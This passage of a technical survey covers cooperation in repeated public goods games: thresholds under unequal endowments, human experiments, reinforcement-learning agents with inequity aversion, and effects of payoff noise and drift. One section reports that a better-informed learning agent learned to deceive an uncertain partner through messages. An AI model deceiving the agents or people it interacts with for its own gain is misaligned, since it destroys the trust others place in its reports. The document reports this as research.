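The grim-trigger threshold for equal players has a more general form, which Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, derive for players with different endowments and multipliers. They also prove that if any equilibrium sustains full contribution, the grim trigger does too. With equal shares of the pot, full contribution can last if every player i with a positive endowment satisfies

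(δ/n) · (sum of f_j·e_j over the other players) ≥ (1 − f_i/n) · e_i

The right-hand side is what player i saves by keeping its endowment for one round. The left-hand side is i's share of the others' contributions, which it would lose from the next round on, discounted by δ. For two players, i and j, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (2 − f_i) · e_i / (f_j · e_j)

The table applies this condition to the running example, with 8 coins divided between X and Y in different ways. The figures are new calculations, not results from the paper.

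| Endowments X / Y | Multipliers X / Y | Each gets if both contribute all | X needs δ of | Y needs δ of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 / 3 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 6 / 2 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 6.0 | never worthwhile | 0.11 |
| 4 / 4 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 5 / 3 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 6.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 6 / 2 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 6.6 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 6 / 2 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 5.4 | never worthwhile | 0.06 |

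The players split the pot equally, so full contribution gives them the same payoff whatever they started with. Suppose X starts each round with 5 coins and Y with 3, and all contributions are multiplied by 1.5. If both contribute everything, each gets 6 coins. If X keeps its coins for one round, it gets 7.25, a gain of 1.25, but if both players then stop contributing, it loses 1 coin per round compared with cooperating. If Y does the same, it gains 0.75 and then loses 3 coins per round. Y therefore has a much stronger reason to keep cooperating.

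At 6/2, X gets 6 coins whether both contribute or neither does, and it can get 7.5 by free-riding once, so full contribution isn't worthwhile for X, however patient it is. Whether this still counts as a social dilemma depends on the definition. Hauser and colleagues require only that each extra coin contributed costs the contributor something and benefits the group, which is true here. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, also require every player to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but X is indifferent between them.

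X and Y could still agree to contribute less. If each contributes 2 coins, they play the equal game on a smaller scale, with the same threshold of one third. X then gets 7 coins and Y gets 3. The total is 10 coins instead of 12, but both are better off than if neither had contributed. An experiment in which players must contribute all or nothing, like the one by Orzan and colleagues, can't detect this partial cooperation.

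With a multiplier of 1.8 for X and 1.2 for Y, X's threshold at 6/2 falls to 0.5. X now loses only 0.1 coins for each one it contributes, instead of 0.25. Cooperation is most stable with a less extreme division. With these multipliers, 5/3 requires a discount factor of only 0.28, lower than the one third required for two fully equal players. An equal division requires 0.44, because the less productive Y has 4 coins to withhold. If the multipliers are reversed at 6/2, so that the richer player is the less productive one, X gets 5.4 coins from full contribution, less than the 6 it would keep without cooperation.

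These thresholds assume grim trigger, under which one free-ride ends cooperation forever. Under win-stay, lose-shift, which successful Q-learners tend to learn, a grim-trigger threshold of t rises to t/(1 − t). The 5/3 pair with unequal multipliers then needs 0.38 instead of 0.28. With equal multipliers, the 5/3 pair would need 1.25, which is impossible. Learning agents that forgive quickly may therefore fail to sustain cooperation at levels of inequality where grim trigger could.

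### What the theory adds

For two players, Hauser and colleagues give the division that requires the least patience:

e_1/e_2 = √( f_2·(2 − f_2) / (f_1·(2 − f_1)) )

With multipliers of 1.8 and 1.2, the best ratio of endowments is 1.63, or about 5 coins to 3. If the multipliers are equal, the best endowments are equal too. In larger groups too, when players differ only in their endowments, an equal division sustains full contribution whenever any division does. Giving nearly everything to one player always prevents full contribution, because the others then have too little to withhold if that player stops contributing.

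When players differ in productivity, dividing endowments equally can make full contribution unsustainable. Hauser and colleagues show this for three players with multipliers of 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1 and a discount factor of 0.3. With equal endowments, the least productive player would need a discount factor of at least 0.43 to keep contributing. By the condition above, full contribution can last if the first two players split the total endowment 3 to 1 and the least productive player gets none of it but still receives a third of the pot.

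They also simulated players who revise their strategies over time. A randomly chosen player compares its payoff with what another strategy would have earned against the same opponents, and the bigger the improvement, the more likely it is to switch. Players sometimes made mistakes, and the grim trigger was then of little use. Cooperation emerged where win-stay, lose-shift was an equilibrium. Moderate endowment inequality helped if the more productive player had the larger endowment, which matches the equilibrium analysis.

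A less stable division can produce more than the most stable one. In the table above, 6/2 is less stable than 5/3 but produces 13.2 coins rather than 12.6, so a patient pair does better with 6/2. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) look for the endowments that maximise total welfare in the best possible equilibrium.

All of this assumes players contribute the same amount every round. Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues (2025) let contributions vary over time in three models and compare the equilibria by two measures: welfare, which is the sum of payoffs, and resource efficiency, which relates welfare to the total contributed. Varying contributions could improve resource efficiency in all three models and could also raise welfare in a model where players can save. A constant contribution rate is therefore not always the right standard for judging a group.

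### What people do

Hauser and colleagues tested their predictions on 203 pairs of people who met online and played at least 20 rounds. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) repeated the experiment with 550 students in Beijing, using different endowments in the same proportions. In both studies the players knew each other's endowments and multipliers. The thresholds and maximum gains below are calculated from the payoffs.

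| Treatment | Endowments | Multipliers | Highest threshold in the pair | Gain if both contribute all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 1 : 1 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Unequal endowments | 3 : 1 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Unequal productivity | 1 : 1 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Aligned (richer player more productive) | 3 : 1 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Misaligned (richer player less productive) | 3 : 1 | 1.3 / 1.9 | none is enough | 45% |

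In the Beijing experiment, people contributed about 70 per cent of their endowments in the three treatments with the lowest thresholds. They contributed significantly less when only endowments differed, and they contributed least when inequality was misaligned, at about 55 per cent. The order of the treatments fits the theory, but the size of the differences fits less well, because people contributed more than half their coins even where the theory rules out full contribution as an equilibrium.

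Aligned inequality produced the largest gain in both experiments. In Beijing, contribution rates were about the same under aligned inequality and equality, and the aligned pairs earned more mainly because more of their coins had the higher multiplier. The larger gain therefore isn't evidence that aligned inequality makes people more cooperative than equality does.

The two studies also found similar patterns in what individuals gave. Under aligned inequality, most of Hauser and colleagues' richer players gave the same proportion as the poorer player, even when this meant giving three times as many coins. Under misaligned inequality, richer players often matched only the number of coins, as in the partial agreement from the 6/2 example, where each player contributes 2. Wang and colleagues found that both players gave everything in 43.5 per cent of rounds under aligned inequality, 26.1 per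 cent when only endowments differed, and 18.3 per cent under misaligned inequality.

The advantage of aligned inequality disappeared when Wang and colleagues changed how the pot pays out. In their threshold game, each player receives a fixed 20 coins from the pot if the multiplied contributions reach a target, and nothing otherwise. Pairs with unequal endowments reached the target less often, whether or not the richer player was more productive, and they missed it most often in the early rounds. With endowments of 36 and 12 and a target of 24, the players could each give 12 or each give half their endowment, and people may disagree about which is fair (see the section on unequal deals). In groups of four, aligned inequality again gave the largest gain in the ordinary game, but both kinds of inequality lowered the gain in the threshold game. A result about inequality in one public goods game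 may therefore not hold in another.

### Unequal incentives and unequal units

Some games that look unequal give both players the same incentives. Tripling all of one player's payoffs triples both its gain from free-riding and its later loss, so its threshold stays the same. Adding a constant to all its payoffs doesn't change the threshold either.

In two asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas that Demir and colleagues reproduce from earlier experiments with people, one player's payoffs are a fixed multiple of the other's. In the first, from 1973, the first player gets 4 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating alone. The second player gets three times as much: 12, 15, −6 and −9. Both players have a grim-trigger threshold of one seventh. In the other game, from 2007, the multiple is one and a half. A selfish player has no reason to treat these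 games differently from symmetric ones.

According to the literature that Demir and colleagues review, asymmetry in games like these still lowers cooperation among people. This suggests that people compare their payoffs with each other's as well as responding to their own incentives. Findings differ on who defects more, with several studies suggesting it is the disadvantaged player and one suggesting it is the player with the higher rewards. These mixed findings are less surprising given that different sources of inequality affect incentives differently. A larger endowment makes free-riding more tempting for the richer player, lower productivity makes it more tempting for the less productive one, and a change of scale affects neither.

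### Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues designed reinforcement-learning agents that compare themselves with others, and tested what happens when the agents are unequal. They used two sequential social dilemmas, which are games where cooperating means following a pattern of behaviour over many steps. Both games have the same conflict between individual and group interests as a public goods game, though neither has a pot or a multiplier.

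In Coins, a red and a blue agent move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour. If both agents collect coins of either colour, on average half the coins go to the agent of the other colour, and the penalties cancel out the gains.

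In Harvest, ten agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so if agents pick an area bare, no more apples grow there. Agents can also "zap" each other with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps. Cooperating means leaving apples unpicked where few remain and not zapping agents that do the same.

Demir and colleagues made two unequal versions of each game:

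| Game | What differs | How |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | rewards | One agent gets 1.5 per coin and loses 3 when the other takes its coin; the other gets 0.5 and loses 1 |
| Harvest | rewards | Five agents get 1.5 per apple and five get 0.5 |
| Coins | power to affect the game | After one agent takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps |
| Harvest | power to affect others | Five agents have a wider beam |

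To check that these games were still dilemmas, the researchers forced some agents to cooperate and measured what every agent earned. Agents of every type earned more by defecting.

The reward versions multiply all of an agent's rewards and penalties by either 0.5 or 1.5, so the behaviour that earns it the most is the same as in the standard game. Still, when purely selfish agents learned to play unequal Harvest, the low-reward agents zapped more than the high-reward ones. Since their incentives were the same, this was probably a side effect of training, in which smaller rewards produce smaller adjustments to the network. The reward versions therefore test what happens when agents compare themselves with others on different scales, rather than the kind of inequality in the 6/2 example, where the incentives differ.

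### How the agents compare rewards

Each agent trains its own neural network with a form of Q-learning. Two existing methods, inequity aversion and social value orientation, make it less selfish by subtracting a penalty from its reward when its fortunes differ from the others'. Both measure an agent's recent fortunes by a smoothed reward,

e_i(t) = γ·λ·e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

where r_i(t) is the reward at step t. (In these formulas e_i stands for smoothed reward, not endowment.) With the settings that Demir and colleagues use, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so the effect of a reward fades by about 11 per cent per step.

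Inequity aversion replaces the agent's reward with

r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

where N is the number of agents and the sums run over all the others. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. An agent that exploits others gets ahead of them, so β discourages it from doing so.

Social value orientation expresses the comparison as an angle. If ē is the average smoothed reward of the others, the agent's angle and its new reward are

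θ_i = arctan(ē / e_i)

r_i − w · |θ_target − θ_i|

An agent has an angle of 45 degrees when it earns as much as the others on average. Demir and colleagues use this angle as the target, so an agent that earns more or less than the others loses reward in proportion to w.

### Why raw comparisons backfired

In a symmetric game, agents that behave alike earn about the same, so a gap in rewards is a sign that someone is defecting, but in the unequal versions a gap appears even when everyone cooperates.

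Take the ten-agent Harvest, and suppose each agent picks one apple every ten steps. The high-reward agents then have an average smoothed reward of about 1.38 and the low-reward agents about 0.46. For Harvest, Demir and colleagues set α to 3 and β to 0.05. Each low-reward agent therefore loses about 1.5 points per step for being behind five others, while its apples bring in 0.05 points per step. A high-reward agent loses less than 0.03 per step for being ahead. (These figures are a rough calculation from the formula, not measurements.)

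In the experiment, the low-reward agents with inequity aversion stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy punishment for falling behind. That can't be the whole explanation, because picking an apple would still have narrowed the gap, so standing still wasn't the best response. More likely, the agents failed to learn to pick apples because the penalty depended mainly on other agents' actions, which would have made it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

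With social value orientation, the low-reward agents had a reason to attack. In the same illustration, a low-reward agent's angle is about 65 degrees and a high-reward agent's is about 32, so both lose reward although all ten agents behave alike. To match a high-reward agent's income, a low-reward agent would have to pick three apples for every one the other picks, which soon strips the trees. It can instead zap the high-reward agent, whose smoothed reward falls during 25 steps out of the game to about 6 per cent of its earlier level, or 0.08, well below the low-reward agent's own 0.46. This lowers the average with which the low-reward agent compares itself.

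The evidence for such attacks is indirect. Both types zapped equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, so Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting them. High-reward agents could have been zapping each other, but they had less reason to, since lowering the others' income would have moved them further from 45 degrees. A count of who zapped whom would settle the question.

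In Coins with unequal rewards, purely selfish agents took coins of both colours and earned an average return of about zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but less from the high-reward agent, and social value orientation barely helped. The inequality isn't the only reason social value orientation did poorly. When Demir and colleagues tested both methods on the ordinary, symmetric Coins, it again did worse than inequity aversion, even with the best settings they found.

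### Three repairs

Demir and colleagues change both methods by scoring each agent relative to its own range of rewards, giving different agents different weights, and replacing global information with what each agent can learn from those nearby.

**Each agent's own range.** The social penalty now uses a normalised smoothed reward,

(e_i − lowest e_i so far) / (highest e_i so far − lowest e_i so far)

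which lies between 0 and 1. The agent's own reward r_i stays as it was. Demir and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 years and the cooperator 3. Judged by raw sentences, the defector looks like the victim. On the normalised scale, the defector scores 1, its best possible outcome, and the cooperator scores 0.

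Normalising works here because it removes only differences in scale and added constants, which don't affect incentives. It works less well for other kinds of inequality. In the 6/2 public goods game with f = 1.5, for example, comparing raw payoffs works better. When both players contribute everything, they get 6 coins each, so inequity-averse agents comparing raw payoffs would incur no penalty. But X's payoffs range from 4.5 to 7.5 and Y's from 1.5 to 6.5, so after normalisation X scores 0.5 and Y scores 0.9, and the agents would lose reward for cooperating fully.

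The method also depends on the agent having experienced its full range of rewards. Demir and colleagues show that these ranges settle quickly during training. But an agent that others had always exploited would have a low "highest reward so far", so even a poor reward could score well.

Each agent's social penalty is multiplied by its own factor φ_i, on the principle that agents with more influence should meet a stricter standard. Demir and colleagues compare this to progressive taxation. In Harvest with inequity aversion, the factor is 4 for low-reward and standard agents and 6 for high-reward and wide-beam agents.

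The researchers choose these factors by hand, so they must already know which agents have the advantage. This isn't obvious in the version of Coins where one agent's thefts affect which coins appear. Selfish agents with this ability earned less than standard ones, because after each theft a run of coins appeared that the other agent could steal. Demir and colleagues gave the standard agent the higher factor (13.5 versus 8 under inequity aversion). They suggest that future agents could learn the factors during training.

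**Local feedback.** The original methods require every agent to know every other agent's rewards at each step. In the new version, an agent reads the normalised score of any agent it can see. For agents out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see, so information about distant agents spreads with some delay. This matters in Harvest, where an agent sees only part of the grid, but not in Coins, where each agent sees everything.

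The arrangement removes the need for a central source of information, but it still assumes that agents report their scores truthfully. An agent that misstated its score might escape a penalty or cause other agents to incur one, and Demir and colleagues don't test this.

With all three changes, the agents did better in every unequal version. In Coins with unequal rewards, inequity-averse agents learned to collect only their own coins. In Harvest with unequal rewards, low-reward agents stayed active under inequity aversion, and under social value orientation the two types no longer differed in time spent out of the game. When five agents had wider beams, the original inequity aversion had widened the gap between the two types, but the revised version closed it. Each result combines ten training runs.

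Demir and colleagues compare the original methods only with versions that include all three changes, so it is harder to tell which change produced the improvement. With inequity aversion, every weight φ_i is at least 4, so the revised agents also have larger coefficients on their social penalties. Part of this increase compensates for normalised scores being smaller than raw ones, but the comparison doesn't show how much. Measuring how much worse the agents do with local feedback would require a version with the other two changes and full information.

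### Is an unequal starting point fair?

Normalising treats two agents as equals when each is doing equally well by its own standards. In Harvest, a low-reward agent and a high-reward agent that pick the same number of apples get about the same score, although one earns three times as much. Normalising also hides the extra five years in the prison example. If those years were unjust, a measure that ignores them is hardly fair. The comparison with progressive taxation doesn't answer this objection, because taxes can move income from rich to poor, while a higher φ_i only makes an advantaged agent more sensitive to its social penalty.

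The method can be defended on the grounds that it is meant to detect defection, and raw rewards do this badly when agents' rewards are on different scales. Pursuing raw equality also didn't help the disadvantaged. In Harvest, the low-reward agents ended up motionless while the others took the apples. Some evidence also suggests that people judge contributions relative to what each person has. When Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to the ordinary public goods game, it fit best when the modelled players disliked unequal proportions and didn't care about unequal amounts.

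This defence supports normalising as a way to train cooperative agents, but it doesn't establish that the results are divided fairly. Whether cooperation reduces inequality depends on the game. In a public goods game with equal shares, full contribution gives rich and poor the same payoff, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment payoffs were more equal than endowments in every treatment where endowments differed. In Harvest, each agent keeps what it picks, so even perfect cooperation leaves the high-reward agents with three times as much. To change that, a designer would have to change the rewards themselves or let agents transfer them.

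## Public goods games with noisy payoffs

In the games described so far, every player knows exactly how much a contribution will return. But people and programs often have to guess what a joint project will return, or the return varies by chance. Whether this noise makes them less cooperative depends on where it enters the game and on how they would have played without it.

### Where noise can enter

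**Observation noise** is random error in what an agent is told about the payoffs, while the true payoffs stay fixed. It can change the equilibrium only if it leaves the players unsure what kind of game they are playing. If a player knows that the multiplier f is between 1 and the number of players n, keeping earns more than contributing at every possible value, so uncertainty about f doesn't affect the player's best choice in a single round. If f might also be above n, the player has to weigh the chance that contributing earns more.

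**Outcome noise** is random variation in the payoff an agent receives. A player who cares only about its average payoff should play a single round as it would without noise. In a repeated game, the equilibrium can change if players see only their own payoffs. A low payoff may then come from either a free-rider or bad luck, so punishing low payoffs sometimes means punishing a partner who contributed.

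**Drift** is a change in the payoffs over time. If every payoff doubles, or rises by the same amount, the equilibrium stays the same, but a learner's estimates go out of date.

**Noise in what others do** includes random moves and punishments of varying strength. Random moves don't affect the temptation to free-ride in a single round, but in a repeated game they can determine which strategies survive, as the fragility of the grim trigger showed. If punishment varies in strength but has the same average, a player who cares only about its average payoff has the same incentives as under fixed punishment.

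### A multiplier that agents can't read clearly

In 2024, Orzan and colleagues tested observation noise on ten deep Q-learners, which use a small neural network in place of a Q-table. In each of 10,000 training periods, two of the ten play 200 rounds with 4 coins each. For each period, f is drawn at random between 0.5 and 3.5, so every agent plays competitive, mixed-motive and fully cooperative games. The network's only input is the agent's reading of f. The noisy condition adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 to the true f, and readings below 0 become 0.

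This is a lot of noise for a range only 3 wide. When f is 1.5, about 40 per cent of readings are above 2 and another 23 per cent come out as 0.

At f = 3.5, where contributing is best for everyone, noise cut the cooperation rate from 0.98 to 0.40. At f = 1.5, it cut the rate from 0.78 to 0.16. The rate rose slightly at f = 0.5 and f = 1.0, but these increases weren't significant under the researchers' strict test. All rates are averages over the last 50 training periods of 20 runs.

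The experiment tests how agents act on one poor reading of f at a time. It provides little evidence about how they handle uncertainty they could resolve by remembering earlier readings and payoffs. An agent with a memory could have removed most of the noise by averaging 200 separate readings, which would be off by only about 0.14. Agents could also calculate f from their payoffs as soon as anyone contributed. For example, two contributors who get 6 coins each can work out that f is 1.5.

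### What a selfish agent would do

A benchmark helps to judge these rates. The one below is a new calculation, not a result from the paper. Take an agent that cares only about its own coins, and that knows both the range of f and the size of the noise. If it contributes its 4 coins, it gets 2f of them back whatever its partner does, so it should contribute when it expects f to be above 2. Since 2 is the midpoint of the range and errors are equally likely in both directions, this happens exactly when the reading is above 2. The agent therefore contributes with probability

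P(reading > 2) = Φ((f − 2)/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives 77 per cent at f = 3.5 and 40 per cent at f = 1.5. Without noise, the same agent would contribute always at 3.5 and never at 1.5. Noise should therefore make selfish agents less cooperative in the fully cooperative game and *more* cooperative in the mixed-motive one, because an agent with a reading of 2.5 can't tell whether f is 1.5 or 3.

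An earlier study by the same group, *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023), fits this pattern. The group trained agents with REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely after it has earned more than expected. Without noise, these agents defected in the mixed-motive game. The group's slides, *Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Grossi, Orzan and colleagues), report that, averaged over 80 runs, the agents cooperated more with noise in the mixed-motive game and less with noise where cooperation is dominant.

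The deep Q-learners moved the other way at f = 1.5 because they started from 78 per cent cooperation, far above the selfish benchmark of zero. Orzan and colleagues suggest that they started so high because deep Q-learning doesn't always converge to an equilibrium. The training range also contains more cooperative than competitive games, so the agents may have carried over habits from the cooperative ones. Noise thus seems to have removed cooperation that selfish agents had no reason to show.

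The benchmark doesn't explain why the deep Q-learners cooperated so rarely once there was noise. They behaved as if they needed a reading of well over 3 before contributing. One possible reason is the scaling of rewards. In the 2023 study, the researchers divided each payoff by the highest one available at that f. Contributing loses 3 coins at f = 0.5, where the highest payoff is 5, and gains 3 coins at f = 3.5, where the highest payoff is 14. After scaling, the loss counts almost three times as much as the gain, and a selfish agent's cut-off for contributing rises from 2 to about 3.4.

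| True f | Deep Q-learners, no noise | Deep Q-learners, noise | Selfish benchmark with noise | Same, with scaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 23% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 31% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 40% | 17% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 77% | 52% |

The scaled benchmark is close to what the agents did. But the 2024 paper describes unscaled payoffs, so the match could be a coincidence, and readers would need the code to find out. If scaling explains the match, part of the harm that the paper attributes to uncertainty comes from how the researchers scored the games.

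Scaling may also explain why the group's own accounts seem to conflict. The introduction to the 2023 paper says that uncertainty made behaviour less cooperative, while the slides report more cooperation in the mixed-motive game. Both can be true with a cut-off of 3.4, because a selfish agent then contributes more often at f = 1.5, but its average contribution rate over the whole range from 0.5 to 3.5 falls from 50 to about 26 per cent.

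### Reputation, fixed norm-followers and imagined partners

Orzan and colleagues tried three ways to restore cooperation under noise. One gives every agent a good or bad reputation that its partner can see. An agent earns a good reputation by contributing when its partner's reputation is good, or by keeping its coins when its partner's is bad. Otherwise it gets a bad one. If the true f is below 1, reputations don't change, since nobody should contribute in such a game.

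They also added "steering agents", which follow this norm without learning. A steering agent contributes if its own noisy reading is at least 1 and its partner has a good reputation.

The remaining method is an intrinsic reward. The agent learns from the payoff it would get against a copy of itself, with a weight of 0.9, and from its real payoff, with a weight of 0.1. Since a copy makes the same choice, the agent compares 4f coins for contributing with 4 for not contributing, so contributing looks better whenever its reading of f is above 1.

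| True f | Noise only | With reputation | With intrinsic reward | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 25% | 36% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% |
| 3.5 | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% |

Both methods raised cooperation where it was useful, but also at f = 0.5 and f = 1.0, where it wasn't. With the intrinsic reward, noise makes such mistakes likely. 40 per cent of readings are above 1 when the true f is 0.5, and half are when it is 1.0.

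Contributing 4 coins changes the pair's total by 4(f − 1), so the pair loses 2 coins at f = 0.5 and gains 10 at f = 3.5. With noise, contributions added an average of about 1.0 coin per agent per round over the four test games. The average was about 1.7 with noise and reputation, 2.0 with noise and the intrinsic reward, and 2.8 without noise. Someone who cares about the total should therefore accept some wasted contributions, unless competitive games are much more common than in this test.

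Steering agents strengthened both effects. With reputation but no intrinsic reward, raising their share of the pool from zero to 90 per cent increased cooperation from 33 to 98 per cent at f = 1.5, from 25 to 98 per cent at f = 1.0 (where the norm already demands contributions), and from 22 to 45 per cent at f = 0.5. When at least half the agents were steering agents, adding the intrinsic reward kept cooperation at f = 0.5 between 13 and 15 per cent. At the 90 per cent share, it also reduced cooperation at f = 1.5 from 98 to 81 per cent.

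The 98 per cent average at f = 1.0 can't include the steering agents' own choices, because half of their readings at that value are below 1, so they should contribute at most half the time. The averages presumably cover only the learners. In a pool of ten with 90 per cent steering agents, that would be one learner per run.

### Messages and attitudes to risk

Agents with poor readings might also ask each other. In the 2023 study, some agents could send a message before anyone acted, and the agents had to work out for themselves what the messages meant. The journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), reports that messages raised cooperation when all agents were equally uncertain, but that when only one was uncertain, the better-informed agent learned to deceive it.

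A selfish sender has a strong reason to deceive its partner. If the partner contributes 4 coins, the sender gets 2f coins, which is a gain at any f, so it always wants its partner to believe that f is high. The same motive exists when both agents are uncertain, which may explain why Grossi and colleagues report that messages between equally uncertain agents raised cooperation in mixed-motive games too. If the two shared their readings honestly, the average would be more accurate, and the selfish benchmark at f = 1.5 would fall from 40 to 36 per cent. The reported rise therefore looks more like agents persuading each other to contribute than like an honest exchange of information.

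Agents may also differ in how much risk they accept. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, model this by raising an agent's return from the pot to a power β and adding the coins it kept:

utility = (return from the pot)^β + (coins kept)

Agents with a β below 1 are risk-averse, and those with a β above 1 are risk-seeking. The risk-averse agents cooperated much less, with or without noise. Under noise, risk-seeking agents cooperated more in games where keeping one's endowment is the dominant strategy.

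The exponent β mostly changes how much the agent values the pot compared with its own coins, so these results are probably not about risk. With β = 2 and f = 1.5, a contributor whose partner also contributes gets 6² = 36, while a free-rider gets 3² + 4 = 13. If the partner keeps its coins, contributing gives 9 and keeping gives 4. Contributing becomes the dominant strategy even though nothing is uncertain. With β = 0.5, keeping is dominant even at f = 3.5. The exponent is also applied to the *expected* return, so two pots with the same average return have the same value to the agent, however much one of them varies.

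### Random payoffs and Q-values

Outcome noise affects a learner through its Q-values. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studies two Q-learners without memory in a Prisoner's Dilemma with noisy payoffs. In each round, a player's outcome is worth either 5 or 0, and cooperating subtracts 2.5 from the player's payoff in both cases. Each player's chance of getting 5 is 20 per cent if nobody cooperates, 50 per cent if one player does and 90 per cent if both do. On average, each player therefore gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2.5 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

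For whichever action currently has the higher entry, Compte's settings give the update

Q ← 0.995 · Q + 0.005 · payoff

Suppose both players are defecting, with entries of 1.25 for defecting and 1.20 for cooperating. Each bad outcome lowers the first entry by half a per cent. After nine in a row, which has a 13 per cent chance, the entry is below 1.20 and cooperating looks better. If the players share their luck, both reach this point together and cooperate in the next round, which probably pays well and raises the entry for cooperating. If each player has its own luck, the chance that both get nine bad outcomes is below 2 per cent. Usually one of them tries cooperating alone, does badly and goes back. (The starting entries are Compte's, but the illustration is new and leaves out random exploration.)

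His simulations show how much this matters:

| Exploration rate | Shared luck: both cooperate | Shared luck: both defect | Separate luck: both cooperate | Separate luck: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 39% | 5% | 82% |
| 10% | 23% | 57% | 8% | 73% |
| 20% | 8% | 64% | 7% | 65% |

When payoffs were fixed, with the same learning rate and a slightly harsher game, pairs that started in mutual defection never left it within 10,000 rounds. Shared shocks therefore help agents leave mutual defection, but separate ones help very little. Both kinds of shock also cut cooperation short, because a run of bad luck while both agents cooperate makes defecting look better, so a pair that starts by cooperating is better off with fixed payoffs.

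A small bias towards cooperating recovers most of the lost payoff. In Compte's version, a player adds a fixed amount to its entry for cooperating before comparing it with its entry for defecting. When both players add 0.06, they average about 1.8 per round, whether luck is shared or separate. Without a bias, they average 1.27 with shared luck and 1.12 with separate luck. Neither player could earn more by switching from 0.06 to another of the biases he tried, so selfish designers might well choose it. Compte presents this as a concern, since for competing sellers "cooperation" means keeping prices high.

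The benefit of shared luck may not carry over to a public goods game with a random f. If nobody contributes, the pot is empty and each player gets exactly 4 coins whatever f is, so bad luck cannot lower the Q-value for keeping. When both contribute, their payoffs vary with f, so bad luck can still end cooperation. A random return on the pot should therefore mostly harm simple Q-learners, unless the value of the coins they keep also varies. This is a prediction from the update rule, not an experimental result.

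Experiments differ on how random returns affect contributions. In *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, Vesely and Wengström found that the presence of both shared and independent risk prevented the usual decline in cooperation over the rounds. *Does Uncertainty Deter Provision of Public Goods?* (2017) reports that people contributed the same amount, with a similar decline, whether or not they knew their returns. Other experiments cited by Orzan and colleagues found that uncertainty about payoffs significantly lowered contributions.

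### Rewards that drift

Suppose two Q-learners in the running example both keep their coins while all payoffs slowly halve. Their entries for keeping fall from 4 towards 2, while their entries for contributing, which they seldom update, stay near 3. Once the entries for keeping drop below those for contributing, both agents try contributing at about the same time. If they had been contributing when payoffs fell, they would have tried keeping instead. Rising payoffs reinforce whatever the agents are already doing.

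Learners can avoid this problem by rescaling their returns in every training period, as in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026). But drift can still disrupt schemes in which agents reward or penalise each other by fixed amounts, such as MATE, where agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. A token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If all payoffs grow tenfold, it must be worth at least 10.

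Their alternative, DRIVE, uses differences between rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts its own reply from its reward. Suppose a lone defector gets 0 and its partner has been averaging −3. The reply is −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the partner with 0. This in effect swaps their payoffs, which makes cooperating the dominant strategy. If all rewards grow tenfold, so do the replies.

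Altmann and colleagues tested both schemes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and a twelve-agent Harvest, but not in a public goods game. During training, rewards rose steadily to five times their original size, decayed to about 2 per cent of it, jumped in steps, or swung up and down. The two schemes did about equally well when rewards were constant. When rewards changed, MATE's performance fell in every case except Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and was sometimes worse than that of agents with no scheme. DRIVE's performance held steady, apart from brief dips when the swings took rewards close to zero.

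DRIVE gets agents to cooperate under drifting payoffs by replacing their selfish rewards with others under which defecting is no longer advantageous. It depends on truthful reports and assumes that rewards change in the same way for everyone. Because the agents compare raw rewards, DRIVE would probably have trouble in a game like the unequal Harvest of Demir and colleagues, where a low-reward agent looks exploited even when everybody cooperates.

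### Punishment that varies by luck

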